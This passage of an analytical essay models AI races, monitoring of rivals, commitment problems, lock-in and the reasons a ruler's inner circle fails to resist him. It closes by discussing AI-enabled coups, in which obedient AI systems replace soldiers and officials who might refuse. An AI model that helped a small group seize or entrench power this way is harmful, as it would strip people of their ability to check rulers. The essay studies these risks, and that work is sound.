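The first term is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing. In it, 2.4 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for growth from the firm's own progress, plus 0.5 for profit lost to a pacing rival, plus 0.9 for the danger. The second term is the profit earned after the rival has found out. The loss from the rival's progress is then 1 instead of 0.5, which raises 2.4 to 2.9.

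Pacing is worth 0.4, so it can last only if B(L), the value of cheating with a detection lag of L, is no more than 0.4. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's formula for L gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 time units, a figure they do not report. With a longer lag, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival detects cheating at once, cheating is worth about 0.345, the same as an open race. Its value rises to 0.377 with a lag of 0.25 and to 0.410 with a lag of 1.

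The longest detection lag at which firms can sustain pacing depends heavily on the hazard. Below a hazard of 0.5, even a very short lag is too long. The maximum is about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.35 at 0.8. Once the hazard reaches 1, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is, because a firm would not want to race even against a rival that never reacted. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.

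These lags do not correspond to specific numbers of months. If firms discounted the future at 30% a year, a discount rate of 3 would make each time unit ten years long, and the maximum lag would be about six years. But if both firms raced, their profits would then grow by only about 10% a year. A model of a faster-growing industry would need different values and give a different maximum lag.

Racing may lengthen the detection lag. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI races encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy could also remove the conditions for pacing, and firms that started racing because they didn't trust each other would find it harder to stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators.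 But racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so prompt detection makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

### When faster news makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates the case for monitoring. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns it has stopped only after a random delay. In one example, two firms that are certain of each other's rationality both eventually stop unless the delay averages more than 15 time units, in which case they can race forever.

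They then suppose that the rival may be of a type that never stops. Two firms might agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep going until it confirmed that the other had stopped. If news travels slowly, waiting for confirmation is dangerous because the race continues in the meantime. If news travels faster, waiting is safer, so both firms may wait and neither stops. If it travels faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, knowing that a rational rival will soon follow.

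Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. With the example's values, an agreement to stop together can work if the delay averages more than about 2.3 time units. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3, rational firms race until disaster strikes. If it is below 0.56, one of them is willing to stop first. Such a low level of trust is enough only because the danger is extreme, with disaster arriving after an average of one time unit of racing.

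A power determined to dominate the world would behave much like the type that never stops, and other powers may be unsure whether they are facing such a power. If so, improving monitoring from poor to fair could make an agreement harder to keep, and the parties might need much faster detection or another source of trust.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Older models give a different reason to worry about transparency. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

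A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, in two cases with two teams each.

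| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the teams are safest if they know nothing about capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak may cut safety in the hope of beating another weak team, and two teams that know they are close will both cut safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams know more about capabilities, but they acknowledge an exception, which the second case shows. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everybody's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

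Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. Their decisiveness parameter, m, determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95%. In one of their examples, races in which everyone knows everyone's capability are safer than races in which each state knows only its own if m is below 6, but more dangerous if m is above 6. This is because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and the second effect is stronger when a tiny lead decides the race.

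Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and American planners, who could not see the real numbers, responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind and led them to speed up. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and cannot test it.

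The older models are consistent with *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because they concern a different kind of information. In the older models, states learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once, so they cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors could confirm that each party was keeping to a limit while revealing as little as possible about how far it could advance if it broke the agreement. This would be hard to arrange for AI, since an inspector who can measure a system's capabilities learns something about both the party's compliance and how far it could advance.

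### When only the loser is ruined

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss lock-in. The disaster in their model ruins both firms, but a power that locked in its own rule would ruin its rivals' prospects and keep its own. Because of this important difference, the analysis below applies their model to a problem it was not designed for.

If the power that entrenches first faces no danger from doing so, its hazard is zero and the model is in the racing-only region. With the values above, racing is worth 0.5 and pacing 0.4, so both sides would rather race, and better monitoring would not change that. The same is true for any hazard to the entrencher below 0.5, however much harm lock-in would do to everyone else.

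Each side would also fear being locked out by the other, which the model omits. This fear counteracts the fear of a shared disaster, because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely but a rival's victory more likely. Armstrong and colleagues represent the fear of a rival's victory with an enmity parameter. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from about 42% to 67%. Even in their model, teams take precautions only because a disaster would hurt the winner too.

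Fear of losing control of the AI could move the rivals out of the racing-only region, because a ruler whose AI systems might turn on him is himself in danger. The effect depends on how large he believes that danger to be. Roussel and colleagues likewise argue that states act on the danger they perceive. An overconfident government would race even if the true hazard were far above the cutoff.

Fear of a clash could have a similar effect. A nuclear-armed state that expected its rival to lock it out might attack first, and the war could ruin the entrencher as well. This danger would depend more on how far one power was ahead of the other than on how far AI was ahead of safety. It would therefore give the leader a reason to stay roughly level with its rival, but would not necessarily give either of them a reason to slow down.

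The racing-only result also assumes that both sides gain when they advance together. That is reasonable for firms in a growing market, but a government may lose more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own, because power is partly relative. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a broader range of payoffs and a hazard that is not too high, the threat of racing forever can sustain pacing whenever both sides prefer joint pacing to joint racing. If a = 1 and b = 2, with no hazard, pacing is worth about 0.286 and racing 0.25, so the threat can sustain pacing. Extending the lag calculation to this case gives a maximum detection lag of only about 0.19 time units.

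This threat works only if the cheater's rival can still carry it out. In the model, a lead makes the cheater richer but never lets it stop its rival from racing. Suppose instead that a lead of 0.1 capability units were enough to disable the rival permanently. A cheater racing in secret gains 0.5 units of lead per unit of time, so the rival would have to detect the cheating and respond within 0.2 time units.

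Even successful pacing might not prevent lock-in. Firms that pace along the safety threshold keep developing more capable systems, which they can control. A government could use those systems to replace its soldiers and officials while respecting every limit on the speed of AI development.

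## Why defensive entrenchment is tempting and hard to undo

Two powers that understand each other perfectly and want no conquest may still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement would always suit both better than fighting. But although a rising power may promise to accept its current share, it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can make it keep its promise. The declining power foresees this and may attack while its chances are still good. Political scientists call the inability to make a binding promise about one's future conduct a commitment problem.

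Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared what Russia would do with its growing army. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have had to give way at some risk to its own survival. Russia might gladly have promised moderation to avoid a war, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

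Better information would not solve this problem. Inspectors could confirm that a rival had respected every limit on its AI systems so far, but they could not know how it would behave with a two-year lead. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states in a plain stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since they could just talk. If he is right, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is easier to solve than the problem of a coming shift in power.

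Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism can explain coups, long civil wars and politicians' attempts to stop their successors from changing a policy. The parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit to how they will divide it later. Each can use its power to secure a share now, though doing so wastes some of the benefits. They fail to agree if one party's strength is about to grow by more than the two would save by avoiding conflict. Defensive entrenchment fits this description even without violence. For example, a governing party that expects to lose the next election might hand law enforcement to AI systems that the next government could not retrain.

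### When acting now pays

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how small an expected decline can make acting now worthwhile. Suppose control over advanced AI is worth 1 per period, and whoever wins it keeps it for good. A power that acts now wins with probability p but loses the equivalent of c periods' benefit by acting. If it waits, it gets the full benefit for one more period, but its chance of winning then falls by D, so it can expect only p − D per period afterward. It discounts the future by the factor d, as in the repeated games above.

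Acting now is worth p/(1 − d) − c, and waiting is worth 1 + d(p − D)/(1 − d). Acting is therefore better when

dD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + c.

The left side is the value of what the power would lose later by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up by acting now. If p is 0.6 and c is 0.5, the right side is 0.9. At d = 0.9, the power should act if it expects its chance to fall by more than 0.1. At d = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.009, so a power that cares a great deal about the distant future would act to prevent a decline of one percentage point.

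This is an illustration, and nobody can measure p or D for a real contest over AI. It assumes that the power knows both numbers, is indifferent to risk, and incurs no further losses if it waits. In Fearon's model, the stronger rival later demands as much as the weaker side will accept, so waiting is less attractive and the required fall is smaller. In Powell's version, conflict permanently destroys part of the prize, so the required fall is larger. The table gives the fall needed in each case when p is 0.6.

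| Model | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified condition, c = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Fearon's model, c = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Powell's model, conflict destroys 10% of the prize | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In Powell's model, patience alone cannot make a tiny decline worth fighting over. If conflict destroys a tenth of the prize, the decline must be at least about 0.11 to justify fighting, however patient the declining power is. If conflict destroys half the prize, no decline is large enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much. Quietly changing whose orders an army's AI systems obey might destroy very little, so the temptation to act early is probably strongest where entrenchment is bloodless.

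Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side would let things get this far when it could limit its own future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Fearon makes a related point about the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. AI might make compensation easier in one respect, since a leader can give its rival a copy of a model and keep the original. But the rival would also need the computers to run it, and would have to believe that the leader had not kept something better.

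Large and rapid shifts in economic power have been "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*, so there are few historical cases to learn from. Opinions differ on how likely AI is to lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think states are unlikely to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

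### Defence that looks like attack

The powers in Fearon's model know each other's motives, but real governments have to guess, often from each other's weapons. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and its foreign secretary insisted that no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans noticed that the same navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

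Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States that want only to keep what they have must then behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this, mainly because its leaders wrongly believed that attack was easier. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage, and the powers could all have been safer behind their own fortifications if they had known this.

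AI does badly on Jervis's second condition, that others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them, and an outsider would have trouble telling which it was for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

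Unlike a navy, entrenchment also protects a government from its own citizens. Suppose a government fears that a rival could bribe or deceive its officers, so it replaces many of them with AI systems. The rival then sees an army that will follow any order without hesitation. The replacement also removes officers who might have refused to fire on the country's own citizens, even if the government only meant to protect itself from the rival.

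Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum recommended building a railway after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### How ten years can become for ever

A government that entrenches itself in self-defence may sincerely intend to stop when the danger passes. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, describes how it could still end up in power indefinitely. The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their position for only ten years. They could use those years to make it very likely that they will hold power for another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Entrenchment could therefore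 become irreversible well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

How long this lasts depends on how the risk changes. As an illustration, if the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before, they have about a 60% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. They would still fall eventually. But if they also halve the risk at each stage, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of never falling. The argument therefore depends on the risk per year continuing to fall quickly, while past regimes have often become weaker with age. MacAskill's reasons for expecting something different come from his wider case for lock-in, and include AI systems that do not age and better forecasting of threats.

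The early stages of entrenchment may be easy to defend on their merits. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring real dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make. Surveillance might reduce these dangers, but it would also help those in power stay there. Past uses of emergency powers raise a similar worry, though rulers then needed people to enforce them.

Even once leaders are secure, they have reasons not to step down. MacAskill writes that they can protect whatever they value better with power than without it. Leaving the future open might even seem "morally reckless" to them, since a fascist movement could one day take over. Longer lives would strengthen the temptation, because leaders would expect to enjoy the benefits for centuries. In the terms used above, their d would move closer to 1.

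Leaving office is also a commitment problem. A departing ruler may want a promise that he will keep his freedom and property, but his successor can break it once in power. Suppose a ruler has a 90% chance of keeping power if he clings to it, and a 10% chance of getting it back if he serves out one more period and leaves. With d = 0.9, the condition above implies that he should cling on unless the harm to him from doing so is greater than seven periods' worth of the benefits of office. This calculation leaves out prison or death, which would make leaving even worse. The more power a ruler has gathered to defend his country, the more harm his successor could do to him with it. Fear might therefore lead him to entrench himself further, even if he no longer wanted to rule.

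### The case for securing a lead first

The best argument for defensive entrenchment is that the alternative may be lock-in by somebody worse. If a brutal regime is about to gain permanent control, a more decent power will not keep the future open by holding back on principle, because the regime will close it.

The AI company Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026), on competition between the United States and China, makes a version of this argument. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will free authoritarian governments from needing human enforcers, and it considers a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by closing loopholes in export controls on advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The essay cites an estimate that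 stronger restrictions would give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic also expects a US lead to make AI safer, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments become reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed if the United States is far ahead.

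Anthropic asks for a lead held by democracies, not for permanent rule over anyone. Voters can remove the governments that would hold this lead, which makes the proposal more attractive than the same lead held by one ruler. But Anthropic also imagines the lead growing and reinforcing itself as allies, markets and talented people gather around the leader. It says the competition has no finish line, and it does not explain when or how the leader would give up its advantage. A lead that reinforces itself becomes harder to overturn, and this is a form of entrenchment even if the leader's motives are good.

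The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic offers a false choice between its own plan and a world shaped by authoritarian AI. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios includes an agreed limit on both sides, an omission that recalls the railway memorandum. Ding also doubts that a new model could change the military balance in weeks, since armies took decades to make full use of electricity. He notes that China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

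Ding gives good evidence that past technologies were adopted slowly, but none of them could do much of the work of adoption, as AI might. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Reorganizing an army around AI would presumably take longer than fixing bugs in a browser. If it took ten years, states would have more time to negotiate and less reason to secure a lead immediately.

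Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War", and argues that the race narrative benefits those who promote it. Anthropic, too, would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The argument could still be correct, but governments should want to hear it from people with less to gain.

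A more basic difficulty is that the rival can reason the same way. Chinese leaders could see American dominance as the worse outcome and conclude that they must secure a lead first. MacAskill gives the example of a fascist, who would be just as anxious to prevent his regime from falling to liberal democracy. Even if one side is better and the argument is sound only for that side, both will act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American attempt to secure a decisive lead might create the rival it was meant to defeat.

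The case for entrenching first depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how likely the winner is to give power back later, and how likely the rival is to lock in its own rule otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open future is worth 1, lock-in by one's own side 0.4, and lock-in by the rival 0. If the attempt has an 80% chance of success, the rival prevails if it fails, and a successful side has a 50% chance of later giving power back, the attempt is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.56. Holding back is then better unless it leaves the rival with a more than 44% chance of locking in its rule. That threshold rises to about 63% if the chance of giving power back is only 10%. It rises to 65% if that chance stays at 50% but the rival's reaction cuts the attempt's chance of success to 50%.

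Much therefore depends on whether the winner would give its power back, and it would find this hard to promise credibly. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two obstacles. First, a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until then. Second, governments change, and even the same leaders may want different things once domination is within reach. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to other countries, and those countries might by then be too weak to do so themselves. Reassurance is easier if the lead is likely to be temporary rather than self-reinforcing, because the promise then has to hold only until others catch up.

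### Whether strong defence would keep the future open

If every power could protect itself, none would need to entrench first for fear of the others. Jervis thinks that when defence is much easier than attack, states can protect themselves without endangering others and can safely wait before reacting to a threat. In a similar spirit, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

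Strong defence would preserve several centres of power, but it would protect bad governments as well as good ones, and a tyrant's subjects would gain little from the freedom of other countries. Jervis himself expected that an extreme advantage for the defender "would tend to freeze the distribution of values". MacAskill adds that the initial division of resources would matter far more, since it might never change. In his most extreme example, the settlement of other star systems, whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began might keep nearly everything if settlers could easily defend those systems.

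It is unclear whether defence will have such an advantage, or keep it. Nuclear deterrence now gives the major powers something similar, because none can shield its cities from retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. In that scenario, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first went to sea, detection science would be fifty years ahead of what was expected at the end of the submarines' service.

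A lasting advantage for defence could also be dangerous before it arrived, because a power that expected its borders to become permanent would have a last chance to change them. Suppose it expects to keep a share k of the world's resources for ever if it waits, but has a 30% chance of winning everything if it attacks now. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.5, attacking is better if k is below 25%. A power that held a tenth of the resources would therefore have reason to fight before borders became permanent, while one that held half would do better to wait. A deal that guaranteed the weaker power a larger share could remove its reason to fight, if the stronger power could not take that share back later.

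## Theories of why people around a ruler fail to resist

Most of a ruler's inner circle may privately want him to stop entrenching himself, and he would fail if enough of them refused his orders together. Economists and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why they often obey anyway, and AI could affect each one.

### Hidden opposition

People who dislike a government often pretend to support it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of social or political pressure. In his model, people choosing a side in public weigh the rewards each side can offer, which grow with its size, against the psychological discomfort of speaking against their own convictions. They ignore any effect on who governs, because one person's influence is tiny.

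A simple version shows how this can keep everyone quiet. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of people he expects to oppose the government openly. Suppose that supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) to him and opposing it is worth S + x − k, where k is an extra penalty for open opposition. He will oppose it if

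S > 1 − x + k/2.

Without a penalty, someone with x = 0.9 speaks out once he expects more than 10% of people to do so. A penalty of 0.2 raises that threshold to 20%. With that penalty, even if everyone hated the government as much as possible (x = 1), each person would wait for more than 10% of the others to speak out, so nobody would start and an outsider would see what looked like universal support.

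Kuran uses the theory to explain why revolutions surprise people. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Such surprises fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Hidden preferences are hard to measure before a revolution, and afterwards people have reason to exaggerate their earlier opposition to the old regime.

Kuran's assumption that one person's choice has no effect fits a crowd better than a ruler's inner circle. The commander of the capital's garrison may know that his refusal could decide the outcome. That gives him more reason to act than an ordinary citizen has, but it also gives the ruler more reason to watch him.

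### One official can make the difference

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a ruler orders ten officials to help cancel an election, and their thresholds for refusing are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The official with a threshold of 0 refuses even if nobody else does. That refusal leads the second official to refuse, which leads the third to refuse, and so on until all ten have refused.

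If the official with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first official would still refuse, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the other nine would obey. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter made the same point with a hundred people in a square who might riot, and warned against inferring what people want from what their group does.

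A ruler can therefore stop the refusals from spreading by influencing only the official who would have refused second. He can promote him, frighten him a little, or keep him from hearing about the first refusal. If all ten officials had a threshold of 1, none would refuse, even though they would on average be far more willing to do so than the original ten.

Real people don't always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes act before their threshold is met or fail to act after it is. In one set of simulations with groups of 100 and an average threshold of 25, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone usually acted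 early and raised participation to the next person's threshold.

Randomness did much less to make the outcome predictable in groups of ten, where the gaps between thresholds are wider and fewer people might act early by chance. A ruler's inner circle is probably closer to ten people than to a hundred. People in the simulations who act too soon can also change their minds in the next round, but an official who refuses too soon may already be in prison.

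### Doubts about what others know

Officials also have to guess what their colleagues will do. Economists study such guesses with global games, in which each player has slightly different private information about the situation. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an example about two investors that applies equally well to two generals deciding whether to refuse an order. If both refuse, each gets a payoff of θ, which is higher when the ruler is weaker. A general who refuses alone gets θ − 1, and one who obeys gets 0.

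If θ is between 0 and 1 and both generals know it exactly, the game is a stag hunt. It is an equilibrium for both to refuse, and also for both to obey. Morris and Shin show that if each general instead sees only his own estimate of θ, which contains a small random error, there is only one equilibrium. In it, a general refuses if his estimate is above 1/2 and obeys if it is below.

A general whose estimate is below 0 obeys, because refusing would be worse for him than obeying even if the other general joined him. A general whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Refusing is therefore worth at most about θ − 1/2 to him, which is negative, so he obeys too. A general with a slightly higher estimate has to take this into account, and the same reasoning repeats for higher estimates up to 1/2. A general whose estimate is above 1 would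 refuse whatever the other did, and similar reasoning works down from there to 1/2.

If θ is 0.4, both generals would gain by refusing together, and both may be almost sure of this. But if their estimates have a standard error of 0.05, each has only about a 2% chance of refusing. If θ is 0.6, each has about a 98% chance. A ruler who loses a little strength can therefore lose the obedience of people who seemed entirely reliable. More accurate private estimates would not make refusal easier, because the cutoff would still be 1/2. Harsher punishment would make refusal harder by raising the cutoff, for example to 1 if a general lost 2 instead of 1 by refusing alone.

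Officials may all know that the ruler is weak without knowing that the others know it. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) makes this point about speculators and concludes that the effect of information depends more on how public it is than on how much of it there is. A ruler might therefore ignore private grumbling but punish an officer who complains at a full meeting, because everyone there would know that the others had heard the complaint too.

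Even when people have private doubts, more than one equilibrium can exist if public information is precise enough compared with private information. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models rebels who use violence to persuade people that discontent is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not.

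### Insiders who could remove the ruler

Besides refusing orders, members of a ruler's inner circle can sometimes threaten a coup to stop him from taking more power. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models this threat, which works only while a rebellion is credible. Each power grab that goes unpunished makes the next one easier. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the inner circle can still threaten the ruler, and "established" once he has become too strong.

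A made-up example shows how insiders could let this happen. Suppose their privileges are worth 100 and a coup would have a 90% chance of success. Each grab by the ruler takes 10 of the privileges and lowers that chance by ten percentage points. A successful coup restores the full 100, while a failed one leaves the insiders with nothing. After the first grab, they have 90 left, while a coup is worth 80 on average. After the second, the figures are 80 and 70. A coup always looks slightly worse than accepting the latest loss, so insiders who never look ahead will eventually lose everything.

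If farsighted insiders could recognise a ruler's first power grab, they would rebel, and a ruler who expected this would not attempt it. But the dismissal of a general, for example, may be the start of a personal dictatorship or a routine reshuffle, and insiders who rebelled at every reshuffle would risk their lives over false alarms.

Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a ruler benefits from letting insiders threaten him, because the threat makes his promises believable. In the model, a leader recruits captains by promising them an income if he wins power and keeps it. Once he has won, he is tempted not to pay. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, the others don't find out. If the captains meet at a court, they can share their complaints, and a ruler who cheats one may lose the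 support of all of them.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and faces a challenger about once every five years. Each side has 15 captains, so they are equally likely to win, and fighting costs each captain 5. With a discount rate of 5% a year, Myerson's formulas imply that each captain must receive at least 2.5 a year to be willing to fight. If the ruler pays all 15 that minimum, his position is worth about 417.

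Now suppose he quietly stops paying one captain. If the parameter for how much numbers matter in battle is 1.5, his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50% to about 47%. But he saves a salary, and his position is worth about 419. The captains can work this out too, so they won't trust him. With these values, an absolute ruler cannot credibly keep any captains. At a court, a ruler who cheated one captain would lose the other 14 too. He would keep all the income until the next challenger arrived, but his position would be worth only 400, so paying everyone is better for him and the captains can rely on it.

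Myerson's court protects the captains but need not protect anyone else. It must also be able to harm the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. A council whose members control no troops or money would probably pose little threat to him.

### When insiders protect each other, or the ruler

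In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why insiders might protect a colleague they dislike. Suppose a ruler has 5 units of power, a minister has 4 and a general has 3, and any group with more than half the total can remove the rest. The ruler and the general together have 8 of the 12 units, so they could remove the minister. But the ruler would then have 5 of the remaining 8 and could remove the general, so the general refuses to help. The ruler could promise to spare him, but nobody could hold the ruler to that promise once the minister was gone. This is known as a commitment problem.

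The same fear can also protect the ruler. The minister and the general have 7 units between them and could remove him, but the minister could then remove the general. Suppose the ruler is about to gain 3 more units by building a security force of loyal AI systems. He would then have 8 units out of 15 and could remove both of them without help. The general may see this coming and still have no safe way to stop it without some assurance that the minister would not turn on him afterwards.

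A constitution might provide that assurance if other people were ready to defend it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. He can violate the rights of one group as long as the other doesn't join it in resisting. The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution helps by stating limits that both accept, so each group expects the other to resist if the ruler crosses them.

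Suppose a ruler violates the rights of one of two groups. The victims lose 6, and each group that resists loses 1. The other group would be worse off this round if it helped. But if it doesn't help, the ruler may violate one group's rights in every later round, choosing the victim at random. The group would then lose 3 per round on average, so it should help if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The ruler can remove this incentive by convincing one group that it will always be safe, perhaps by sharing with it what he takes from the other.

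A limit on a ruler's power is a better signal for resistance when violations are obvious. If a president who is allowed two terms begins a third, everyone can see it and knows that everyone else has seen it. A ban on abusing emergency powers is less useful because people may disagree in good faith about what counts as abuse. Each official may then doubt that the others see the president's conduct as he does, and that doubt can be enough to stop everyone from acting.

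### What AI could take away from insiders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning and weapons design. Such AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy, most directly by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part.

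Even partial replacement could make refusal much less likely. Suppose a government stops functioning if 40% of its staff refuse to work, and all its officials face the same risks. In a global game with many players, an official on the verge of refusing acts as though the share of his colleagues who refuse is equally likely to be anything from none to all. He therefore sees a 60% chance that the refusal will succeed, and he joins it if his gain from success would be more than two-thirds of his loss from failure.

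If AI systems that always obey do half the work, 80% of the remaining officials must refuse. The chance of success then appears to be 20%, so for refusing to be worthwhile, an official must gain four times as much from success as they would lose from failure. Once AI does more than 60% of the work, the officials cannot stop the government even if they all refuse. This calculation includes only benefits to those who refuse. If bystanders benefit too, each official has another reason to let somebody else take the risk.

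A coup might not require AI to do most of the army's work. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

AI soldiers would also free a ruler from Myerson's credibility problem, since they would fight without any promise of income. But a leader who will need nobody after seizing power cannot credibly promise to reward the people who help him seize it. Forethought warns that he could replace even his closest allies. Insiders who understood this might refuse to help while he still depended on them. However, each might fear that he would succeed anyway and that those who had refused would be the first he removed.

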